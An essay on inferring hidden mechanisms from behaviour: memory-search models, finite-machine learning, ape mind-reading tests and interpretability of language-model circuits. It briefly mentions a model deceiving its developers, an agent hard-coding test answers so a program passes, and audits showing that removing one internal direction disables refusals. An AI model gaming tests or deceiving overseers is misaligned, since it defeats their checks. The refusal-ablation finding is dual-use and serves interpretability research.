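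In a serial search at the full rate *v*, the probability that the current comparison is still running after time *t* is also e^(−*vt*). The two searches therefore have the same distribution of completion times, not just the same average. With Sternberg's slope and two digits, the serial search makes one comparison after the other, each taking 37.9 ms on average. In the parallel search, both comparisons run at half speed until one ends, after 37.9 ms on average, and the other then runs at full speed for an average of another 37.9 ms. If the serial search takes the digits in random order, even a complete record of which comparison ended when would not distinguish the two searches. More trials of Sternberg's experiment would not help, because the likelihood ratio would always be 1.

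This is mimicry of the kind Anderson described, but it does not need a translation at every step or a faster brain to make up for the extra work. It is also a plausible account of how people might search. Townsend's *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes* gave general definitions of parallel and serial systems, summarised which exponential systems an experimenter can tell apart, and suggested ways to design stronger tests.

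Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, points out that response times that do not rise with the number of items can be strong evidence of parallel processing, because a serial search could produce them only by speeding up each comparison in proportion to the length of the list. Response times that rise in a straight line are weaker evidence, since they mainly show that capacity is limited. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, warn that researchers have often confused capacity with architecture, meaning the serial or parallel arrangement of the parts. They distinguish both from the stopping rule, which determines when the search may end, and from dependency between the parts.

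Some psychologists preferred the serial explanation because it seemed simpler. Townsend replied that simplicity is hard to measure and can favour the parallel explanation. With practice, for example, a rising line sometimes becomes nearly flat. A parallel search that gains capacity would explain this with a smaller change than a serial search that turns into a parallel one. He also thought that researchers who agreed to call a process serial for convenience would soon believe it was serial.

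### Experiments on which the two searches disagree

Townsend collected several experiments that could better distinguish serial from parallel search. In one, every item on a display is a target, and the person may respond after finding any of them. A serial search needs only one comparison however many targets there are, so response times should stay the same. In many parallel searches, the fastest comparison tends to finish sooner when there are more of them, so response times should fall. Falling response times would therefore rule out the simple serial model, but constant ones would not rule out a parallel search, because in the capacity-sharing search above the wait for the first comparison does not depend on *n* either.

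Another method limits the time people have to look. Suppose people see five items together for 200 ms in one condition, and the same items one after another for 200 ms each in a second. A serial process has about 40 ms for each item in the first condition and 200 ms in the second, so people should make more errors in the first. A parallel process has 200 ms for every item in both. Two studies that Townsend cites used this method and supported parallel processing. He and his colleagues then changed the second condition, showing each item alone for only 40 ms. Now a serial process should do about equally well in both conditions, but a parallel one should do worse in the second. The results again favoured parallel processing. Townsend cautioned that a few serial and parallel models might still be indistinguishable.

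These experiments record accuracy, which can show things that response times do not. If something interrupts a serial process, at most one item is half finished, whereas a parallel process may have several half-finished items. If people process items in parallel, they should therefore more often confuse several of them with similar-looking ones. Townsend noted that in some response-time experiments, a serial model can reproduce everything a parallel one predicts, but not the reverse. In accuracy experiments, parallel models are often more flexible.

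### Systems factorial technology

The most developed of these methods, now called *systems factorial technology*, grew out of another of Sternberg's ideas. In 1969, he proposed changing two features of a task that each affect a different stage of the work. If the stages follow one another, the delays should add up. Townsend and others worked out what should happen if the stages run in parallel, and extended the method from average times to whole distributions of times.

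The experimenter keeps the number of subprocesses at two and makes each of them slow (L, for low speed) or fast (H, for high speed). This gives four conditions: LL, LH, HL and HH. In HL, for example, the first subprocess is fast and the second is slow. For each condition, the experimenter estimates S(*t*), the probability that the person has not yet responded by time *t*, and then calculates the *survivor interaction contrast*:

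SIC(*t*) = [S_LL(*t*) − S_LH(*t*)] − [S_HL(*t*) − S_HH(*t*)]

The first bracket is the effect of slowing the second subprocess when the first subprocess is slow, and the second bracket is the same effect when the first subprocess is fast. SIC(*t*) is the difference between these effects, and its pattern over time depends on the architecture and the stopping rule.

Consider a parallel process that responds as soon as either subprocess ends. Suppose the two are independent and have exponential durations, with rate *l* when slow and *h* when fast. The person has not responded by time *t* only if both are still running, so we multiply their probabilities:

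- S_LL(*t*) = e^(−*lt*) × e^(−*lt*) = e^(−2*lt*)
- S_LH(*t*) = S_HL(*t*) = e^(−*lt*) × e^(−*ht*) = e^(−(*l* + *h*)*t*)
- S_HH(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × e^(−*ht*) = e^(−2*ht*)

Putting these into the formula gives

SIC(*t*) = e^(−2*lt*) − 2e^(−(*l* + *h*)*t*) + e^(−2*ht*) = (e^(−*lt*) − e^(−*ht*))²

The contrast is a square, so it is never negative. The durations need not be exponential for this to hold. For any two independent subprocesses, the contrast is the effect of slowing the first on its probability of still running at a given time, multiplied by the corresponding effect for the second. If slowing a subprocess never makes it more likely to have ended by then, both effects are positive or zero, and so is their product. If the person has to wait for both subprocesses, the contrast is the same product with a minus sign.

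The table gives the pattern for each combination of architecture and stopping rule. The numbers are for subprocesses with exponentially distributed durations, averaging 200 ms when slow and 100 ms when fast. The last column gives the same contrast calculated from average response times, which equals the area under the SIC curve.

| Architecture | Response when | Pattern of SIC(*t*) | At 100 ms | At 600 ms | Contrast of averages |
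|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | One ends | Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serial | Both end | Negative, then positive, with equal areas | −0.045 | +0.022 | 0 |
| Parallel | One ends | Never negative | +0.057 | +0.002 | +17 ms |
| Parallel | Both end | Never positive | −0.057 | −0.002 | −17 ms |

The full curves can distinguish the two serial processes in the table, which average times cannot. They also help identify a fifth possibility, *coactive* processing, in which two channels pool their information before the person decides. The contrast of averages is positive for both a coactive process and a parallel process that stops at the first finisher, but the coactive curve dips below zero before it rises.

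In a real experiment, the person also needs time to see the item and press a button. If this extra time is independent of the search, it spreads the curve out but cannot make a non-negative curve dip below zero.

### What Townsend and Fifić found

In a 2004 study, Townsend and Mario Fifić applied this method to a version of Sternberg's task. They needed to speed up or slow down each comparison in a person's memory, so they used the fact that people take longer to reject an item that sounds like the one they are looking for.

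Townsend and Fifić ran the experiment in Belgrade with invented words made from Serbian sounds. Some words used the consonants F, S and V, and others used L, M and N. A person memorised two words and then saw a target. When the target was NAL, both comparisons were slow if the memorised words were MAL and NAM, and both were fast if they were VAS and FAV. When the target was LAM and the memorised words were FAS and NAM, only the second comparison was slow. Townsend and Fifić analysed the trials on which the target was not one of the two words, because a person has to check both words before correctly answering "no".

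Only five people took part, but each did about 40 sessions' worth of trials, with 128 trials in each block. The target appeared either 700 ms or 2,000 ms after the words. Participants made errors on less than 1% of the analysed trials.

| Participant | Short delay: size of contrast of averages | Pattern | Long delay: size of contrast of averages | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 ms | Serial | 7 ms | Serial |
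| 2 | 5 ms | Serial | 21 ms | Parallel |
| 3 | 37 ms | Parallel | 43 ms | Parallel |
| 4 | 15 ms | Serial, with some doubt | 27 ms | Parallel |
| 5 | 10 ms | Serial | 36 ms | Parallel |

All the contrasts marked "parallel" were statistically significant and negative, as a parallel search predicts. None of those marked "serial" were significant, and Participant 4's after the short delay was positive. Townsend and Fifić also relied on the shapes of the curves. Participant 1's curves went from negative to positive after both delays, whereas Participant 3's were overwhelmingly negative. If Townsend and Fifić had averaged the five participants' results, they would have concluded that everyone searched serially. Sternberg's straight line was an average over eight people, so it could have hidden similar differences.

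The evidence for parallel processing is stronger than the evidence for serial processing, because a significant negative contrast shows an interaction, while a contrast close to zero may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect one. The curves provide a further test, because a serial search should also produce a particular shape, but the simple serial model fitted Participant 4's short-delay curve poorly. The delay also had the opposite effect to the one expected by some psychologists, who had associated parallel searches with short delays. Townsend and Fifić treated that result as very tentative.

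Fific, Van Til and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Short-term Memory Scanning Using The Systems Factorial Technology*, later ran a similar experiment with 200 people, who each came for one session, and reported converging evidence. They could sample individual differences far more widely, but had much less data to classify each person.

### The assumption of selective influence

The method depends on *selective influence*, the assumption that each manipulation affects only the subprocess it is meant to affect. In the Belgrade experiment, the sound of the first word must change the time for the first comparison but not the second. The assumption would fail if, for example, a similar-sounding first word made people more careful with the second.

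Without this assumption, researchers cannot infer the architecture from the curves. Suppose that in a parallel process, one subprocess always finishes instantly and both manipulations affect the other. The response time is then the duration of the second subprocess. That duration can vary in any way across the four conditions, so the process can reproduce any four response-time distributions, including those of a serial search.

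The capacity-sharing search is a more realistic example. Suppose one comparison needs 200 ms at full capacity and the other needs 100 ms. A serial search takes 300 ms. If the comparisons run at the same time, each at half speed, the shorter one ends after 200 ms. The longer one is then half done and needs another 100 ms at full speed, so the total is again 300 ms. All the capacity is in use until both comparisons finish, so the total is always the same as for a serial search, whatever the distribution of the durations, and so is the SIC curve for a person who must finish both comparisons. This search violates selective influence, because slowing one comparison delays when the other can use the full capacity.

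The serial patterns in the Belgrade data are therefore also compatible with a parallel search that passes all its spare capacity to the unfinished comparison. But they are evidence against a parallel search that runs its two comparisons independently, even if both are slow.

A stopping rule that lets the person respond as soon as either comparison ends could distinguish the serial search from the capacity-sharing one. Under this rule, a serial search in random order gives a contrast of zero. With exponential durations, the capacity-sharing search gives (e^(−*lt*/2) − e^(−*ht*/2))², which is positive whenever the manipulation has an effect. The two searches produce the same distribution of response times when all the comparisons are equally fast, as in Townsend's original mimicry, but different distributions when one comparison is slower than the other.

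Experimenters can partly check selective influence from behaviour. At every time *t*, people should be at least as likely to be still working when either subprocess is slowed as when it is not, so S_LL(*t*) should never be below S_LH(*t*) or S_HL(*t*), and neither of these should be below S_HH(*t*). If the curves cross, something is wrong with the assumption, but it may still be false when they do not cross, as it is for the capacity-sharing search.

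The patterns also cover only some of the possible architectures. Townsend mentions that more complicated networks, in which some steps must wait for others while the rest run at the same time, could produce the same interaction as a parallel process. He thought these networks less likely, and recommended using several methods with different assumptions. He also expected the answers to apply narrowly, because in psychology a small change in the task often changes the result. None of these tests would answer Anderson's question about pictures and propositions.

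### Angluin's algorithm and machines of limited size

For finite machines, computer scientists can prove how much a tester will learn. In 1987, Dana Angluin published L\*, an algorithm for working out an unknown machine by asking two kinds of question. The learner can ask what the machine outputs after any sequence of inputs from its starting state. The learner can also propose a complete machine, and a teacher either confirms that it is right or supplies a sequence on which the proposed machine gives the wrong output.

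A box has one button and a lamp that is on only at the start and after every third press. The learner finds that the lamp is on after no presses and off after one or two. The simplest machine that fits these results has two states. Its lamp starts on, and the first press turns it off for good. The learner proposes this machine, and the teacher replies that the lamp is on after three presses.

The learner had treated one press and two presses as leading to the same state, because the lamp was off after both. But one more press leaves the lamp off in the first case and turns it on in the second. The learner therefore also starts recording what happens after one more press.

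| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | Off |
| 1 | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On |
| 3 | On | Off |

There are now three different rows, since the last is the same as the first. The learner proposes a three-state machine that repeats every three presses, and the teacher confirms it.

After each wrong proposal, the learner distinguishes at least one more state. If the smallest machine with the right behaviour has *n* states, the learner therefore makes at most *n* − 1 wrong proposals. Angluin proved that the total work grows only as a polynomial in *n* and the length of the longest counterexample. This is far less work than trying every sequence of inputs.

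A sealed box does not come with a teacher who knows what is inside. Angluin showed that the learner can use randomly chosen test sequences instead, but the result is then only probably and approximately right. A tester who knows the maximum number of states can do better. Suppose the lamp box has at most three states. The two-state guess and the box then have at most five states between them, so by the result from Moore's machines any difference must appear within three presses, and it appears at the third. The three-state guess and the box have at most six states between them, so four presses are enough to confirm that guess.

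The answer is reliable only if the assumed limit on the number of states is correct. A box with four states could also show on, off, off, on, off, and then turn its lamp on at the fifth press instead of the sixth. A tester who wrongly believed there were only three states would stop before the fifth press.

For machines with more than one button, M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 described finite sets of tests that are conclusive in the same sense. The tester begins with a proposed machine of *n* states and assumes that the real one has at most *m*. Each test takes the machine through one of the proposed transitions, adds up to *m* − *n* further inputs, and ends with a sequence used to distinguish the proposed states. The full set of tests covers every possible combination of the further inputs. If the real machine passes them all, it behaves the same as the proposed one on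 input sequences of any length. The number of tests rises steeply with the number of extra states the tester allows for. With two buttons, there are 1,024 combinations of ten extra inputs and more than a million combinations of twenty.

In 2015, the computer scientists Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll used this method on programs that set up encrypted internet connections. They sent the programs messages, recorded the replies, and built a state diagram for each one. They then looked for states and transitions that should not have been there, and found new security flaws in three programs, including the widely used OpenSSL.

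Angluin's algorithm finds the smallest machine with the right behaviour, so it cannot reveal a duplicate circuit or show how the parts are wired. It also requires the tester to return the machine to its starting state before each input sequence. Resetting is easy for most programs, but impossible for Moore's lamp box once it enters state 4.

### The goggles test for mind-reading in animals

Animal psychologists face a version of the same problem. A chimpanzee may avoid taking food that a dominant chimpanzee is looking at. It may understand that the dominant chimpanzee can see the food, which psychologists call *mind-reading*, or it may have learned that animals whose faces point towards food tend to defend it, which requires no idea of seeing. The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that most experiments cannot separate these explanations, because a mind-reader has to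 work out what others see from visible cues, such as the direction of the face, and a cue-reader can respond to the same cues directly.

In 1998, the British psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way to test whether chimpanzees understand that others see or have only learned how others behave. A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles with frames of different colours. Both pairs would look opaque from the outside, but the wearer could see through only one. The chimpanzee would then meet people wearing the goggles. It would never have watched anyone else wear them, so it could not have learned how wearers behave. If it treated people in the see-through pair as able to see and people in the other pair as unable to, it would have to be using its own experience of the goggles.

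In 2015, Katja Karg and colleagues gave chimpanzees experience of objects that all looked opaque from where the animals later sat, although some were transparent from close up. The chimpanzees used this experience when competing with a person for food, but not when following a person's gaze.

In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested nearly fifty great apes, mostly chimpanzees and bonobos, using a barrier that looked the same from a distance whether it was opaque or see-through up close. Some apes learned from their own experience that it was opaque, and others that it was see-through. The apes then watched a film in which an actor saw an object go into one of two boxes and went behind such a barrier. While the actor was behind it, another character took the object away. The actor then came back to look for the object, and an eye tracker recorded which box the ape looked at before the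 actor reached for either.

If the barrier was opaque, the actor should still have believed that the object was in the box, but if it was see-through, the actor should have known that the object was gone and had no reason to choose either box. Apes that had experienced the opaque barrier more often looked first at the box where the actor would expect the object than at the other box, while those that had experienced the see-through barrier showed no such preference.

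An ape that used only the cues in the film should have looked at the same places whichever barrier it had experienced, so comparing the two groups could show whether the apes used anything else. Heyes had suggested that apes in an earlier study with similar films might have been responding to movements and distractions on the screen, without thinking about the actor's mind. But such features should have affected both groups in the same way, which makes this kind of simpler explanation less likely here.

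The philosopher Robert Lurz objects that the goggles test still does not isolate the idea of seeing. An ape could learn from its own experience that a barrier blocks the direct line between an animal's eyes and an object. It could then expect the actor to search where the object was when the actor last had an unblocked line to it, without attributing any experience of seeing. Alternatively, the ape might remember only that it could not find or follow things from behind the barrier, and expect others to have the same difficulty.

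These explanations require more of the ape than the one the test was designed to exclude, because it would have to apply what it had learned about itself to the actor when nothing visible showed whether the actor's view was blocked. Defenders of mind-reading can reply that an animal with such a flexible notion of a clear line to an object already has much of what people mean by understanding that others see. The experiment is good evidence against a simple rule about visible cues, but much weaker evidence that apes think of seeing as people do.

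The result also depends on where apes look during a short film. Other laboratories have had trouble repeating some false-belief experiments that used similar measures with human children and adults. The group with the see-through barrier was expected to show no preference, which could also happen if the apes were not paying attention. A version in which each group is expected to look at a different box would be a stronger test.

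### Limiting the hypotheses

All these tests need a limited set of hypotheses and a manipulation for which those hypotheses predict different results. Slowing one comparison is informative only if the experimenter assumes that the speed of the other stays the same. A few presses can show what a box does only if the tester knows how many states it may have. The goggles test rules out animals that respond to cues they learned by watching others, but not animals that apply a rule about blocked lines of sight from their own experience.

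Moore's and Anderson's arguments remain correct because the rivals they construct lie outside these limits. A tester can sometimes justify a limit with more behavioural evidence. For example, a different stopping rule can expose a search that shares its capacity. Other limits need a different kind of evidence. An engineer could show that a box has no more than three states by counting its memory cells, but not by pressing its buttons.

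## The view that one must measure and intervene inside the system

An engineer has to open a box to count its memory cells. Researchers can look inside a neural network in the same way if they have its program, because they can read and change every number in it. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Its main tool is the *internal intervention*, in which an experimenter changes a component inside the system, rather than its input, and observes the effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach, arguing that safety measures based on behaviour can fail against a model that deceives its developers.

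This is a reason to look inside, but it doesn't settle which questions require doing so or how many measurements they take. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a general answer, which they tested on small artificial networks and language models.

### The information distance

The theory covers any claim that a number calculated from a mechanism is above a threshold, such as the claim that φ, the quantity from integrated information theory, is above half a bit in a certain network. A *certificate* is a rule for when to stop testing and assert the claim. Its error level, α, is the highest probability of asserting the claim if it is false, whatever the mechanism and however long the experiment runs.

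How quickly an experimenter can reach that point depends on the *information distance*, D\*:

D\*(θ) = max_w inf_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_θ,a ‖ P_θ′,a)

- θ is the system's true mechanism, and θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false.
- *a* is one of the permitted tests. Each test sets the system to some state, lets it run and records certain parts of it.
- w_a is the share of trials that the experimenter spends on test *a*.
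- P_θ,a is the set of probabilities of the possible results of test *a* if the mechanism is θ.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio from one trial when θ is true.

The sum is the average evidence per trial against one rival. The "inf" selects the rival against which this evidence is weakest, and the "max" selects the division of trials that makes the weakest evidence as strong as possible.

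In the example of the two adding boxes, if the box contains the rule, a three-digit sum gives a likelihood ratio of 19 with probability 0.95 and of 1/19 with probability 0.05. The average logarithm is 0.95 × ln 19 − 0.05 × ln 19, or about 2.65. For a two-digit sum, the average is zero. If the table is the only rival, the tester should type only three-digit sums, and D\* is 2.65.

With more rivals, the tester may have to mix tests. Suppose one test yields 0.1 per trial against a first rival and nothing against a second, while another test does the reverse. A tester who uses only one test will never rule out one of the rivals. Dividing the trials equally between the tests yields 0.05 against each rival. Any other split yields less against one of them, so D\* is 0.05.

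He and colleagues proved that a certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D\* trials on average. At α = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 20, or about 3, so the minimum is about 30 trials if D\* is 0.1 and about 60 if D\* is 0.05. For the adding boxes, the minimum is 1.13 trials. A tester who waits for odds of 20 to 1 would need at least two sums, because one right answer gives only 19 to 1.

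If D\* is zero, as it is for someone who is allowed to type only two-digit sums, no number of trials is enough. Anyone using a certificate with a 5% error level will then assert the claim at most 5% of the time, even if it is true.

The minimum number of trials can be well below the number a test actually uses. In one simulation, He and colleagues tested a claim about four unknown success rates with a design that started with no information about the rates and adjusted as results came in. At an error level of about 5%, it took 4.65 times the minimum on average. The ratio fell towards 1 as they lowered the error level. Fixing the number of trials also limits the chance of certifying a true claim. With D\* at 0.1 and ten trials, that chance is at most about 56% at the 5% level.

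The formula does not favour internal measurements. Townsend recorded only responses in his memory experiments, but given his assumptions, the experiments had a positive information distance for some claims about serial and parallel search.

### Two networks with the same outputs

To show that behavioural tests can have an information distance of exactly zero, He and colleagues built two four-unit networks. In the first, which is recurrent, each unit reads the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units do this correctly with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The second is a feedforward chain, in which the first unit switches on at random and each later unit correctly copies the one before it about 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets the first unit and reads the output two steps later, from the first unit of the recurrent network or the third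 unit of the chain.

In the recurrent network, the starting states of the other three units each enter the calculation twice by the second step. They cancel out, because adding the same number twice never changes whether a total is odd. The first unit's starting state enters three times, which has the same effect as entering once. The output therefore equals the input unless an odd number of the four relevant updates went wrong. The probability of an even number of errors is

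½ × (1 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70) = 0.578,

where each factor is twice a unit's reliability minus one. In the chain, the output equals the input unless exactly one of two copies went wrong, which gives ½ × (1 + 0.394 × 0.394), again 0.578. The probabilities match from all 16 starting states. Yet φ is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and zero in the chain.

An experimenter can distinguish mechanisms that outputs alone cannot by also reading a single interior unit after the first step. Even with a sensor that gives false readings 10% of the time, the expected evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Reading all four units reduces this to about four trials.

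The two networks match only at the chosen delay. When He and colleagues compared the recurrent network's first unit with the chain's second unit after one step, the probability of being on differed by as much as 0.477. They also proved that unfolding any recurrent network of this type can produce a feedforward network that matches it at any one chosen delay. Unfolding a four-unit network for a delay of two steps takes twelve units. They conclude that the unfolding argument rules out deciding between such mechanisms by behaviour alone, but not by other means.

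### What partial recordings leave out

Internal recordings can also have an information distance of zero if they leave something out. He and colleagues took a similar recurrent network and recorded only three of its four units, one step after setting the starting state. The fourth unit's reliability does not affect the other three in that step, so the recordings contain no information about that reliability, even though φ depends on it. In the worst case they found, networks with any φ from 0 to 1.13 bits would produce identical data. No four-unit network can have a φ above 1.21 bits, yet an honest 95% interval for φ must then be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however many trials the experimenter runs.

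They then simulated an experimenter trying to tell which of two conditions has the higher φ when the conditions differ only in the hidden unit. Recording the other three units after one step failed in all 256 simulated experiments, even with four times the budget. Recording all four units succeeded every time. Recording the same three units after a second step, when the hidden unit has had time to affect them, also succeeded every time, but only with the larger budget.

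With two hidden units, more recording time no longer helps. In a five-unit network, recordings of the other three units depend only on the product of two numbers that measure how reliable the hidden units are. These recordings therefore can't distinguish a network with values of 0.40 and 0.80 from one with 0.50 and 0.64, however long they run, because both products are 0.32. Setting one of the hidden units by hand just once makes the data differ, which is the strongest argument for intervening as well as measuring.

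### Circuits in language models

A *circuit* is a set of a network's components that can perform a given task on its own. He and colleagues searched language models for circuits made of *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. In their main task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then stops just before naming the person John gave a drink to. The model should continue with "Mary". In a second version, the "donor" sentence, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John".

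The researchers ran the model on the first sentence but replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last word with those from the donor sentence. The intervention counted as a success if the model then preferred "John". They defined the size of the circuit as the smallest number of heads whose replacement succeeds on more than 90% of sentences.

They applied this test to ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model with 144 attention heads. The runs differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data.

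| Training run | Accuracy on the task | Heads in the smallest sufficient set found | Success rate of the best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | 5 | 28.9% |
| 1 | 98.1% | 2 | 86.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 1 | 99.4% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 3 | 75.4% |
| 4 | 98.6% | 3 | 27.7% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 3 | 23.6% |
| 6 | 98.9% | 2 | 61.4% |
| 7 | 98.5% | 2 | 67.3% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 1 | 97.8% |
| 9 | 96.0% | 2 | 88.9% |

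Some of the differences in circuit size come from the threshold. Runs 1 and 9 would have circuits of one head if the threshold were 85%. But no choice of threshold explains why one head is enough to produce the answer almost every time in run 2 and less than a quarter of the time in run 5, although the two models are about equally accurate.

The circuit can also change during training while accuracy stays about the same, so a tester who tracks only accuracy can miss the change. In the original run, accuracy remained between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end at step 143,000. Meanwhile, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set grew from one head to five, changing size twelve times.

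The method does not find a small circuit for every task. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated pair of random words. In four of the ten runs, the smallest sufficient set the search found had twelve heads, and in the other six it found no sufficient set of twelve or fewer.

### What it costs to certify a circuit

The number of interventions needed to certify a circuit depends mostly on how close its success rate is to the threshold. If the threshold is τ and the best set of heads exceeds it by a small amount Δ, then D\* is approximately Δ²/(2τ(1 − τ)), so halving the gap quadruples the number of interventions. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the best set of three heads succeeds 90.5% of the time, and certifying that three heads are enough at the 90% threshold took a median of 93,916 interventions. In another model with the same architecture, the best pair succeeds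 96.3% of the time, and certifying that two heads are enough took 528.

A similar problem affects φ, which can jump when the mechanism changes only slightly. To calculate φ, one finds the cut through the network that does the least damage per severed connection, then reports the total damage from that cut. A tiny change in the mechanism can switch the selected cut from one through three connections to one through ten. In one family of networks, this switch raises φ from below 0.273 bits to above 0.870. Close to such a jump, the claim that φ exceeds half a bit may be true by a wide margin and still take millions of trials to test, because the experimenter has to determine which cut does the least damage per connection.

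Researchers often skip certificates and estimate a circuit's success rate from a batch of prompts, which is risky when the true rate is near a threshold. A set of heads that succeeds on 89.5% of prompts in the long run will, by luck, succeed on at least 91 out of 100 more than a third of the time. In GPT-2 small and five similar models, He and colleagues found that estimates from 100 prompts led to claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the rate was still 16%. Their certificates produced no such claim in 3,600 audits.

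They then audited seven language models trained to follow instructions, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the Mary and John task, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they first searched for promising sets of heads and tested them in a pilot. They then wrote down each claim, the sets that might prove it and the resources they expected to need, before starting the audit on fresh prompts.

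They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of them. The three failures all involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. The best sets in those cases succeeded about 98.0% to 98.1% of the time, which was too close to the threshold to certify within the limit of 200,000 interventions. Each certified set also exceeded its threshold on a separate sample of prompts.

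This is strong evidence that researchers can settle claims of this kind and plan how many interventions they will need to do so. But the certificates took only 340,000 interventions in total, whereas the searches and pilots that produced the candidates took 8 million. The theory gives only the number of interventions needed to prove that a set of heads works once researchers have found it.

Most of the certified claims are also only upper bounds on the size of the circuit, which are easier to establish than exact sizes. A single working set of three heads shows that at most three are needed, but showing that two are not enough requires ruling out every pair, which took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions per model. He and colleagues could establish the exact size of the circuit in only six of the 16 combinations of model and task. In one family, models of three sizes all named capitals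 with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the middle-sized model used exactly two heads and the other two used exactly three.

They also audited how models refuse harmful requests. Earlier research had traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, which is a fixed pattern that researchers can add or subtract. In five models, they needed only 120 to 200 interventions to certify that removing a direction of this kind prevents refusal more than 90% of the time. The models refused between 65% and 91% of 572 harmful requests before the direction was removed, and at most 1.4% afterwards. Adding a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The refusal rate alone would not have shown that one intervention could switch refusal off.

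### Many explanations of one network

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, criticise researchers who find a component that affects behaviour and call this a mechanistic explanation. A full explanation would also describe the steps by which the parts produce the result. In their example, a study of how language models recall facts located components that carry a fact, but intervening on those components did not reliably change the fact as expected. Similarly, neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits were involved in speech, but understood what the parts did only after they had proposed the steps of the computation.

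Someone who spells out the steps may still find several accounts that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

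In the first, they tested every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output by removing the rest, and kept the parts that still gave the right answer every time. They found 85 such circuits. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if anything above 0.25 counts as "on", but "and" if the threshold is 0.75. Each neuron's interpretation had to be consistent with those of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of 535.8 each.

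In the second, they started with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looked for places in the network where each might be running. They required that changing a step of the algorithm always have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 places that met this requirement, including some for each algorithm. An experimenter who had tested only one of the algorithms would have found perfect support for it.

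As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second.

These totals may overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm running in different neurons, and many of the 85 circuits may share most of their parts. The networks were also tiny. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model that uses the same components for thousands of tasks might therefore have fewer valid explanations. But nobody has shown that the problem disappears in large models, and the last few layers of a larger network, trained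 to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The results of He and colleagues are less discouraging about where a computation happens. In each of five models the size of GPT-2 small, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient for the task about Mary and John. So the smallest circuit was unique, at least when one counts whole heads and uses a threshold of 90%. But this does not show whether the pair's computation has only one good description.

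One response is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts what the network will do and how to change it. If the goal is to remove refusals, it may not matter whether another direction would work as well. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses needs stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. They suggest that an explanation should have to account for all of the network's internal states, with a justification for any component left out. They also recommend the approach of Vilas and colleagues, which is to describe what a system does, the steps it follows and the parts that carry out those steps, and to use each description to test the others.

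### From internal findings to behaviour

An internal finding may also be of little help in predicting how a system will act. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make this point about AI agents, programs that take a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*. They write that internal analysis can support strong claims about causes within a system, but that its findings are difficult to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. They see internal analysis and behavioural testing as complementary, and mainly criticise the habit of judging agents only by whether they succeed.

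One of their examples is an agent that has to fix a bug so that a program passes a set of tests. It might repair the underlying fault or just write in the right answers for the tested cases, and the program would pass either way. A tester can find out which it did by examining its edits. Another example is a shopping agent that recommends whatever has the highest ratings, regardless of what the customer wants. A tester can change the ratings and see whether the recommendations change too. In earlier work, Cherep and colleagues built a system that alters web pages before an agent sees them, and found that leading agents were far more sensitive than people to prices, ratings and nudges.

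By one definition, a behavioural test must give different results for any two agents that differ in the property of interest, even if both have the same score. This standard is demanding because it covers every such pair, and a tester can rarely check them all.

The properties they have in mind belong to an agent's *policy*, meaning how it would act in each situation. Two agents with the same policy therefore have the same strategy, even if their circuits are completely different. In principle, a tester who could put the agent in every relevant situation could settle claims of this kind without looking inside. But the same tester might learn nothing about whether a network is recurrent or whether one head carries an answer.

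Cherep and colleagues say that internal findings are hard to translate into claims about behaviour, but they do not test this. The ten Pythia runs give the claim some support. A researcher who had found the one head that carries the answer in run 2 could not assume that a single head does so in run 5, and would not yet know how either model behaves on other tasks. The refusal audits are evidence against the claim, since one internal change altered the response to nearly all of several hundred different requests. But that audit counted a response as a refusal if a stock phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in its first twelve tokens (words or word fragments). It did not examine what the models did next or how they would act as agents with tools and goals, which would take another behavioural test to find out.

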